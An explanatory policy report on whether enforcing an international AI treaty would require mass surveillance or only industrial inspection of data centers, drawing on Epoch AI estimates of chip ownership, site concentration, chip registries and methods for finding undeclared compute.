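# Data-center inspection or mass surveillance: what enforcing an AI treaty would require

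## What is the argument about inspection and surveillance?

Several groups of AI researchers want governments to slow, cap or halt the development of the most capable AI systems by international treaty. Their main worry is that companies may build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at all intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. A country that kept to such a treaty while a rival secretly broke it would fall behind, so each government would want proof of what the others were doing. Opponents of these treaties say that only a worldwide system for watching people could provide that proof. Supporters say that frontier AI is built in large data centers full of expensive, specialized chips, and that checking those would resemble inspecting factories.

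### Compute, training and inference

The dispute depends on how much computing power, or compute, developers need to build an AI system. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a US national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. That is a little more than 10^15 operations a second for each unit. At that pace, a thousand H100s would take about nine days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, a number that comes up often in this dispute.

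Training is the computation that produces or changes an AI model, as in the nine-day run. Inference is the use of a finished model, such as when somebody asks a chatbot a question. The writer Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2026), says the price of inference falls by about 98 percent a year. Because the same chips can do both kinds of work, inspectors enforcing a treaty that forbids new training but allows existing services must find out which kind a chip is doing. The distinction also matters for privacy, because the public's questions and documents pass through the machines during inference.

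### The objection as critics first put it

Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, both opponents of a pause, set out the surveillance objection in an online debate in 2023. Barnett started from an estimate of the computing done by the human brain, which suggested that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with only about 10^24 FLOP. That much computing cost roughly $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Barnett reasoned that if an international ban on hardware raised prices by 1,000 percent, progress in hardware at the historical rate could cancel the increase within about a decade.

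Methods also improve. Barnett cited an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision had been halving roughly every nine months. Much of that progress comes from small experiments and openly published ideas, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to police research and publication. Countries would also have a strong motive not to cooperate, much as tax havens do now, because AI could make a country that defected enormously rich.

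Barnett therefore concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a "global police state". To show what that might look like, he borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to monitoring stations. Barnett called his conclusion uncertain, and he did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting such a state. He was arguing against an indefinite pause and was undecided about a brief one.

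Belrose doubted that governments could ever set up a global pause that achieved its aims. If they did, she thought enforcing it would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny", a danger that comes as much from the enforcing body itself as from its methods. She also expected enforcement to get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

The opinion article *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) extended the objection to proposals for building controls into AI hardware. It argued that these controls could let a third party monitor how much someone was using a chip or cluster of chips, and for what kind of work. Barnett had been thinking of a future in which AI was cheap enough to need policing everywhere, but governments might require these monitoring devices much sooner.

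### Two proposals

Most of the argument since then has been about two detailed plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to cause human extinction, published one of them, a draft treaty, in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop development, potentially for decades, until it can go ahead safely.

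The limits on training come in three bands, with figures that the authors offer as examples:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they may train without either.

A separate hardware rule bars anyone from keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a declared and monitored facility. This rule is a much stronger barrier to a forbidden run than to an unapproved one in the middle band. At the pace implied by Epoch AI's estimate, 16 H100s running continuously would need about a year and a half to reach 10^24 FLOP, but less than six days to reach 10^22.

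Scher and colleagues would look for the chips using a combination of supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers, state intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on them might later make some of this access unnecessary.

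The draft also covers research, because better methods can make AI more capable without more compute. It would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine the treaty's own verification. States would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs. The draft presents this as manageable because it estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. It describes the whole scheme as technically sufficient for 2025 conditions, but says advances in AI would probably weaken it.

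The other plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is better known as Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario that its authors call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander wrote some of it but is not a listed author, and he describes how the deal would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

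The two governments would start with new chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so the governments would order those firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check that they comply. Next, the governments would locate existing chips. Most are in data centers that are too large and use too much power to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through sales records. Finally, they would move the chips into licensed data centers, which the plan calls "whitesites", where each country's auditors could inspect the other's operations.

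The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a government that hid the other 1.5 percent and trained a military AI on them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project concedes that many essential verification systems do not yet exist.

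Plan A is looser than the MIRI draft in some respects and stricter in others. It sets no permanent FLOP limit. The United States and China would together raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. From the mid-2030s, they would hold it for some years at about the level of the best human experts. Companies would have to publish the research behind their models. The plan includes measures to slow the improvement of methods but doesn't limit what researchers may tell one another. One reader criticized this omission at length in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. After 2030, however, nobody could train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that would let either government halt work at any data center in the plan.

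### The charge against Plan A, and the reply

Critics reacted to Plan A within days, and in stronger language than in 2023. Alexander quotes the phrases "Orwellian dystopia" and "global panopticon". A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that the plan would give the American and Chinese governments "real-time universal monitoring of all compute". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists ten main criticisms, one of which equates compute controls with authoritarian rule.

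Mowshowitz also noticed that the people who make this charge mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. They think liberty would be sacrificed to prevent an imaginary danger, while someone who expects superintelligence within a few years weighs the same sacrifice against a catastrophe. The disagreement over surveillance is therefore partly about how soon superintelligence will arrive, which facts about chips or inspectors can't settle.

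The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes a more specific complaint, about inference. Under Plan A, optical taps in data centers would give governments physical access to AI traffic as readable text, at a time when people would be using AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. The essay's author compares this to a government having access to every file on your computer. Plan A promises "zero data retention" for some consumer use, meaning that AI companies would not store what users type, but the author found nothing in the plan that would hold either government to the promise. One of Plan A's authors replied that the outlook on surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the deal would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more inference under zero retention.

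Alexander's reply to the general charge is that chip rules are ordinary industrial regulation. He goes through them one by one. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that house the chips would register with the government and submit to inspection. Owners would need permission to resell. Data centers would have to be secure against cyberattack, and those that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running. The United States, he observes, already treats the makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax in much this way. (Whether medicines, or uranium, are a fair comparison is a dispute of its own.)

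Alexander then separates two ways a regulation can do harm. It can burden the thing it regulates, and he guesses that AI chips would cost a few percent more. It can also justify a wider growth of state power, as the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches. He argues that talk of a surveillance state must refer to this second harm, and he sees no reason why more paperwork for chip factories and cloud companies would cause it. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulation is. He concedes that the plan would also end the release of new open-weight models, and might bring a temporary tax on consumer hardware if its production grew very fast.

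He adds that much of this has already happened without protest. By his account, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers in January 2026 to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to have outside laboratories test their chips' performance.

### What the two words mean

The two sides often use different words for the same measure, so the definitions below define each term by what officials watch, how many they watch and why.

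| | Industrial inspection | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| What officials watch | The sites, equipment and records of a regulated business | People: what they say, buy, read or do |
| How many | Only those who hold the regulated goods or run the regulated sites | People in general, up to whole populations |
| For what reason | To check whether the business follows a particular rule | To collect information with no particular reason to suspect each person |

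An audit of a chip factory is inspection by every criterion. Alexander gives a clear example of surveillance when he says that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. The bank is a regulated business, but its records are about everyone who has an account.

Other measures don't fit neatly into either column. The interviews in the MIRI draft would question people, but only members of a small profession, and officials would choose them for their skills, not necessarily because they suspected them of anything. An optical tap is attached to a data center, and an inspector might use it only to confirm that the chips are doing inference. But if the tap yields readable text, it also exposes the conversations of everyone who uses the service.

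## How concentrated is the computing power used for AI?

The comparison with factory inspection assumes that a small number of sites hold most of the world's AI chips. Inspectors could probably cover a few hundred large facilities, but not tens of thousands of small ones. How concentrated AI computing looks depends on whether you count owners, users, sites or countries. The owner of the chips has the purchase records, while the user, often a different company, decides what runs on them. The number of sites determines how much work inspectors have, and the country a site is in determines which government has to give them access.

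### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that capacity came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

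Nobody publishes a list of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from financial data. It uses the main chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they have sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. The second step is rough, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership shows. Nvidia, the largest seller, discloses only that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Epoch AI raised this to about 13 percent for 2025 because Meta's spending had grown quickly. Oracle's share is harder to work out because few analysts have estimated its purchases.

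The world total has gaps too. It covers chips from five makers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon), leaves out smuggled ones, and uses each chip's advertised peak speed to convert it into H100-equivalents. It also stops at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI calculated the shares before the figures for early 2026 were final. Still, only a very large error would overturn the main finding. A government that could read the purchase records of five companies would know about most of the world's AI chips.

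Inspectors might not know who owns the buildings. Oracle leases many of its data centers. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the data center capacity delivered in China and rents nearly all of it, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Inspectors at such a site would have to deal with the landlord as well as the company that owns the chips, and possibly with a third company that rents the chips.

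### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, mostly from the hyperscalers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave firmer numbers for the same date:

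| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is among the more reliable ones because the company has disclosed how much power its data centers can draw. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because both labs belong to companies that also use AI chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

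The best estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Their share of the world's total depends on how many chips were running. Makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, in which case the five developers used 38 percent of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 51 percent. The five therefore probably used less than half, but this is not certain. The count also leaves out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might raise the share by as much as 5 percentage points.

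The remaining chips serve smaller AI companies, people running open-weight models, and work on images, robotics and biology. Their owners could switch many of these chips to training a large language model. Inspectors who visited only the five leading developers would therefore miss roughly half of the chips that could be used to break the treaty, and perhaps more.

That could change within a few years. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Nobody knows whether companies can keep growing that fast. AI companies' investment in chips and data centers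 is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing at this rate unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centers. It treats buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a chip owner or operator. Its newest count covers 99 sites, mostly in the United States, and these are the five with the most compute:

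| Site | Chip owner | Users | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

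Prometheus is the only site where a single company both owns the chips and has sole use of them. A site with more than 1 gigawatt (GW) of capacity can draw enough power to supply a city the size of San Diego, and all 99 sites together have 15.7 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Supporters of inspection are right that nobody could hide sites like these.

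The largest sites are also growing fast. Colossus 1, another SpaceXAI data center, set the record for computing power in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled about every seven months since. Colossus 2 fits that trend almost exactly, with nearly 15 times as much compute as Colossus 1 after 27 months. The record for electrical power has risen more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

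Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicts that no site will be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

The size of the largest site has grown only slightly faster than the world's total stock of AI computing power, which triples in a year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. At the end of 2025, the largest site held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3 percent of the 16 million then running.

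### The United States and China

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) instead measured where the machines were located. They used public information on about 500 systems built since 2019 and found that 75 percent of the systems' combined computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Their data misses an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the world's capacity, but they think the split between countries is still broadly representative.

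China looks larger still if you count data centers of every kind, including those with no AI chips. On that measure, Everlyn and colleagues put China at over 24 GW of capacity and the United States at 56 GW. China has plenty of buildings and electricity but is short of advanced chips, because of American export controls. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, produces roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

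The effect is visible at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They ruled out one of the site's three zones because its buildings had too little cooling equipment for powerful AI chips. They found four finished buildings in the other two zones and looked for signs of activity, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored blurs from turning fans. Three of the four seemed to be running. They estimated the power available for computing from the cooling equipment, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

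One estimate put Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power at the time, and is about 5.5 percent of the newest count for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW for the operating buildings, which means Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for each unit of compute. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the largest American sites may have more than 3 million.

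After a broad search of China's data center hubs, Cottier and Bye thought only two other sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A treaty that covered only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore apply to many American data centers and perhaps two or three Chinese ones, or none. To apply in practice to both countries, it would need a much lower threshold, which would bring in many more sites.

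The two governments would also need other countries to cooperate. DayOne Nusajaya, one of the largest sites outside the United States, is in Malaysia. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that Chinese cloud companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. These companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies.

### Are there a few hundred sites?

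The best public evidence on the number of sites also comes from Epoch AI, which looks for data centers in news reports, company statements, building permits and satellite images. It began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 3, 2026, it estimated its coverage at 46 percent. The interval around that estimate is very wide, from 30 to 79 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the site data.

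Epoch AI's figures for single sites are uncertain too. It says its estimates of a site's electrical power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Estimates of computing power can be further off because they also depend on which chips the site uses. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September, the estimate had fallen to about 32,000, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia. The later estimate assumes that the site uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

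Excluding Zhangbei, about 25 sites in the June data were operating with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and about 40 with more than 10,000. These are minimums, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first and says it may miss many smaller than 100 MW. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 100 MW site would have nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, so the public count is unreliable for sites below about 100,000.

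It is possible to work out a maximum as well. In September, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with a combined 13.9 million H100-equivalents, which it took to be 44 percent of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 32 million, with about 18 million at sites Epoch AI had not found. Dividing the 18 million by a minimum size gives the largest number of additional sites that could exist above that size:

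| Size of site | Operating sites known in June 2026 | Most that Epoch AI could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 25 | About 180 |
| Over 10,000 | About 40 | About 1,800 |
| Over 1,000 | About 40 | About 18,000 |

The real numbers must be well below these maximums, because reaching them would require every missing site to be exactly the minimum size. The maximums are also uncertain. If Epoch AI's September coverage was between 30 and 79 percent, the maximums could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly twice the values given here.

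For sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, the calculation is too imprecise to be much use. A cluster that size needs only one or two megawatts and could fit into part of an ordinary data center. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 data centers outside China and over 1,000 inside it, and any of them might have room for one. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that an official Chinese count from 2023 listed 633 large data centers but only 60 "intelligent computing" centers. Most data centers may therefore have few AI chips or none, but nobody has published a count to confirm this.

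The list compiled by Pilz and colleagues is much longer than Epoch AI's, but it can't fill this gap. A system qualified if, when it opened, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system. By March 2025, that threshold equaled roughly 2,000 of the chips then in use at Colossus 1, but much smaller systems had qualified in earlier years. Counting the entries would mix old machines with new ones, and the list omits most of the world's capacity anyway.

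No published count supports the figure of "a few hundred" sites. It is a reasonable guess for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, though the evidence is consistent with anything from about 40 to nearly 1,900. It is probably too high for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a treaty had to cover every site above 1,000, the number could be in the thousands.

### How a few sites can hold most of the chips

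The word "most" can be true of the chips and false of the sites. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small number of very large items make up much of the total, as with the sizes of cities or personal fortunes. Suppose that the largest AI data center in the world has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the second-largest has half as many, the third-largest a third as many, and so on. The 10,000th site would have 100. Adding them all up gives:

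1,000,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 9.8 million H100-equivalents

| Sites inspected | Smallest site inspected | Share of all sites | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

One percent of the sites hold more than half of the compute. Half of the sites are tiny, with 200 H100-equivalents or fewer, so somebody who visited ten sites at random would probably conclude, wrongly, that AI computing was spread thinly across the world.

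The table also shows that inspection quickly becomes less productive as more sites are added. Going from 10 sites to 100 covers about 2.3 million more H100-equivalents. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about the same amount but takes ten times as many additional visits.

The largest real data centers are closer in size than this pattern predicts. The fifth-largest site in Epoch AI's count has about half as much compute as the largest, whereas the formula would give it a fifth. There are therefore more very large sites than in the example, and inspectors would have to visit more places to cover the same share of the chips. Epoch AI often misses smaller sites, so how steeply sizes fall among them is unknown.

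### A small share can still be a lot of chips

In the example, inspectors who visited the 1,000 largest sites would cover 76 percent of the compute. The other 9,000 sites would together have 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the largest site.

The same is true of much better coverage, such as the 98.5 percent that Plan A expects. If the world had about 32 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, the missing 1.5 percent would come to about 480,000. That is nearly six times Horinger's computing power, and slightly more than the largest data center in the world had at the end of 2025. Working together, the missing chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than half an hour. In practice they would probably be scattered, and whether scattered chips could train one model is a separate question.

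Whether 480,000 is too many depends on what the treaty is for. Plan A is meant to stop either government from racing ahead of the other, so the share of chips matters more. A country with 1.5 percent of the chips would be competing against rivals with most of the rest, which is why Plan A predicts that cheating would pay off so slowly. The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed size, so the absolute amount matters more. A model above the limit is just as dangerous if its builder has only a tiny fraction of the world's chips.

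The amount also depends on when a treaty begins. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, the same 1.5 percent would come to about 4.3 million H100-equivalents after two years, more than Epoch AI expects any single site to have at the start of 2028. Governments would then have to find 99.8 percent of the stock, instead of 98.5 percent, to keep the missing chips to 480,000. Registering every new chip at the factory would stop the unregistered stock from growing, which is a good reason for Plan A to begin with new chips and look for the old ones afterwards.

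## How would chips and undeclared data centers be found?

Governments enforcing an AI treaty would have to track new chips and find the ones already in use. New chips are easier, because officials could record each one before it left the factory. Millions of older chips are already in data centers, offices and warehouses around the world, and some reached their owners illegally.

### From the factory to the rack

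Several companies handle an AI chip before anyone can train a model on it. Each could keep records for inspectors:

| Step | Who does it | What they could record |
|---|---|---|
| Making lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips need | Which factory has each machine |
| Making logic chips, the processors that do the calculations | TSMC in Taiwan, with about 90 percent of the most advanced | How many it makes, and for whom |
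| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | How much each customer buys |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory, and testing | TSMC and specialist contractors | The serial number of each working chip |
| Assembling servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | Which chips are in each server, and who bought it |
| Installing servers | Cloud and AI companies | The building and rack |

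The TSMC figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who published it in November 2025. They also thought that only two or three plants could run the process used to make most AI chips. Some of the same processes make phone chips, but inspectors could tell the two apart because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

These records would be most useful together. A company that wanted to make AI chips secretly would need both processors and memory. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory, and that in one year the memory makers report selling 6.6 million stacks while the packaging plants report one million finished chips. That leaves 600,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips, and inspectors would want to know where they went. The numbers would never match exactly, because some stacks would be faulty or still in storage.

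It is no longer safe to assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. But another designer adds little work for inspectors if it uses the same factories, and TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips.

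Huawei is a bigger exception because it relies on Chinese factories. Its output is small compared with Nvidia's, but a treaty would still have to put inspectors in Chinese chip plants. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty because most governments, including those of the United States and China, do not recognize it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

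### What a chip registry would contain

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry, an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. It also proposes identity checks on buyers, checks on chips' locations after sale, and a "chain of custody" that records every change of hands.

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to hand over a list of its covered clusters, including the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require permission and 14 days' notice, so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, because an owner could otherwise report good chips as scrap and keep them. Any factory that inspectors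 could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Older chips in sets too small to count as a covered cluster would stay off the list. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these chips and notice if anyone was assembling them into larger sets. The draft considers registering every chip as powerful as an H100 but rejects the idea, partly on the expectation that few loose chips will be left once governments have listed all of the clusters.

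A registry would cover most of the world's chips fairly soon, even if it began with new ones only. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, chips sold after the registry began would make up 60 percent of it after one year and 84 percent after two. The treaty might slow this, since the draft lets the United States and China limit how many chips the world makes.

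Inspectors would have to check even a complete registry in person, because its entries are only claims. A serial number shows that a chip was made, and a sales record shows who bought it, but neither proves that the chip is still in the rack.

### Searching for chips already in use

An appendix to the MIRI draft lists eleven ways to find chips and rates how useful each is for clusters of different sizes. The table shows the ratings for nine of them when a government searches its own territory. "High" means very useful, and "some" means helpful but not reliable.

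| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | High | High | Some | – | – |
| Electricity records | Some | Some | – | – | – |
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | Some | Some |
| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and informants | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Mandatory reports by owners | High | High | High | High | High |
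| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | – | – | Some | High | High |
| Monitoring the black market | – | – | Some | High | High |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | High | High |

Satellites and electricity records don't work for finding small clusters because these use too little power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. That takes a substation and large transmission lines, and the waste heat shows up in thermal images. Burying the lines would be slow, and the digging would be visible in satellite images. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

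High electricity use does not prove that a building contains AI chips, because aluminum smelters and desalination plants can use as much as a large data center. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to make sure that nobody has converted one into a data center, which they say is impossible to mistake for anything else from inside.

For clusters of about 1,000 chips, investigators would depend more on records and interviews. They would collect several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, compare them with what owners had declared, and visit buyers whose numbers did not match. They could also interview people who build and run data centers, including technicians who install the cooling.

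Finding the smallest clusters would require methods closer to ordinary police work. Officials could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, or watch repair shops that deal in smuggled hardware. They could also reward owners for coming forward, by buying their chips or by offering them cheap electricity if they moved the chips to a monitored site and used them remotely. The appendix gives no method for finding a single H100, and its timetable lists "never" for registering them.

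The ratings change when one government is checking another. Stings are no longer an option, because few countries would let foreign agents run them on their soil. Electricity data becomes more valuable, since a foreign government has fewer alternatives and can see transmission lines from space. Whistleblowers go from somewhat useful to very useful at every size, probably because a government hiding its own project will not investigate itself.

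These ratings are the authors' judgments, not trial results. Epoch AI's work on Horinger supports the ratings at the top of the table, though satellite images show buildings better than they show which chips are inside. Scher and colleagues are less confident about smaller clusters. They say it is unclear how hard clusters of 1,000 chips would be to find, and think the search "may start to become quite difficult" below 100.

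### How fast the search would have to be

The appendix also sets deadlines for registering clusters, and calculates how quickly each size could reach the draft's two limits on training:

| H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 3 hours | 12 days |
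| 100 | Day 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 117 days | 32 years |

These times are a little longer than those implied by Epoch AI's estimate because they are based on chips running at half their advertised speed.

Below 100,000 H100s, the deadlines closely match the training times only for the smallest cluster in each group. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, begun on the day the treaty started, would take 12 days on exactly 1,000 H100s, and officials should have found that cluster by day 10. The owner of 900 H100s could finish the same run in 13 days, but officials would have until day 100 to find the cluster. By then the total could be nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025.

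The draft reduces this risk by asking governments to know about their own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. Owners of smaller clusters would have to report them during the first 100 days. The two-year deadline is for tracking down clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, including any that owners failed to report. This deadline conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives countries 120 days to register everything, but it seems more realistic.

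Large data centers could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. Officials would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into a smaller number of secure buildings, and the owners could keep using the chips over the internet, much as cloud customers do now.

### Challenge inspections

Any country in the treaty could ask for a challenge inspection if it had credible information about forbidden AI work at a site in another country. The draft sets these rules:

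- The treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection.
- The host country must then let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
- During those 24 hours, officials from another member country may watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it.
- The host country and the country that asked must both approve the inspectors.
- No country has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year, unless the council changes the limit.

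The checks on vehicles matter because chips are easy to move. A standard server holds eight H100s, so someone with three servers would be over the 16-chip limit and could load them into a van in an afternoon. An owner with 10,000 H100s would have to move 1,250 servers, which is much harder to do in a day without being seen.

Twenty visits a year is far too few for a general search. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 data centers in China, and visiting each once at that rate would take more than 50 years. Challenge inspections are a way to settle suspicions that sales records, satellites or informants have already raised.

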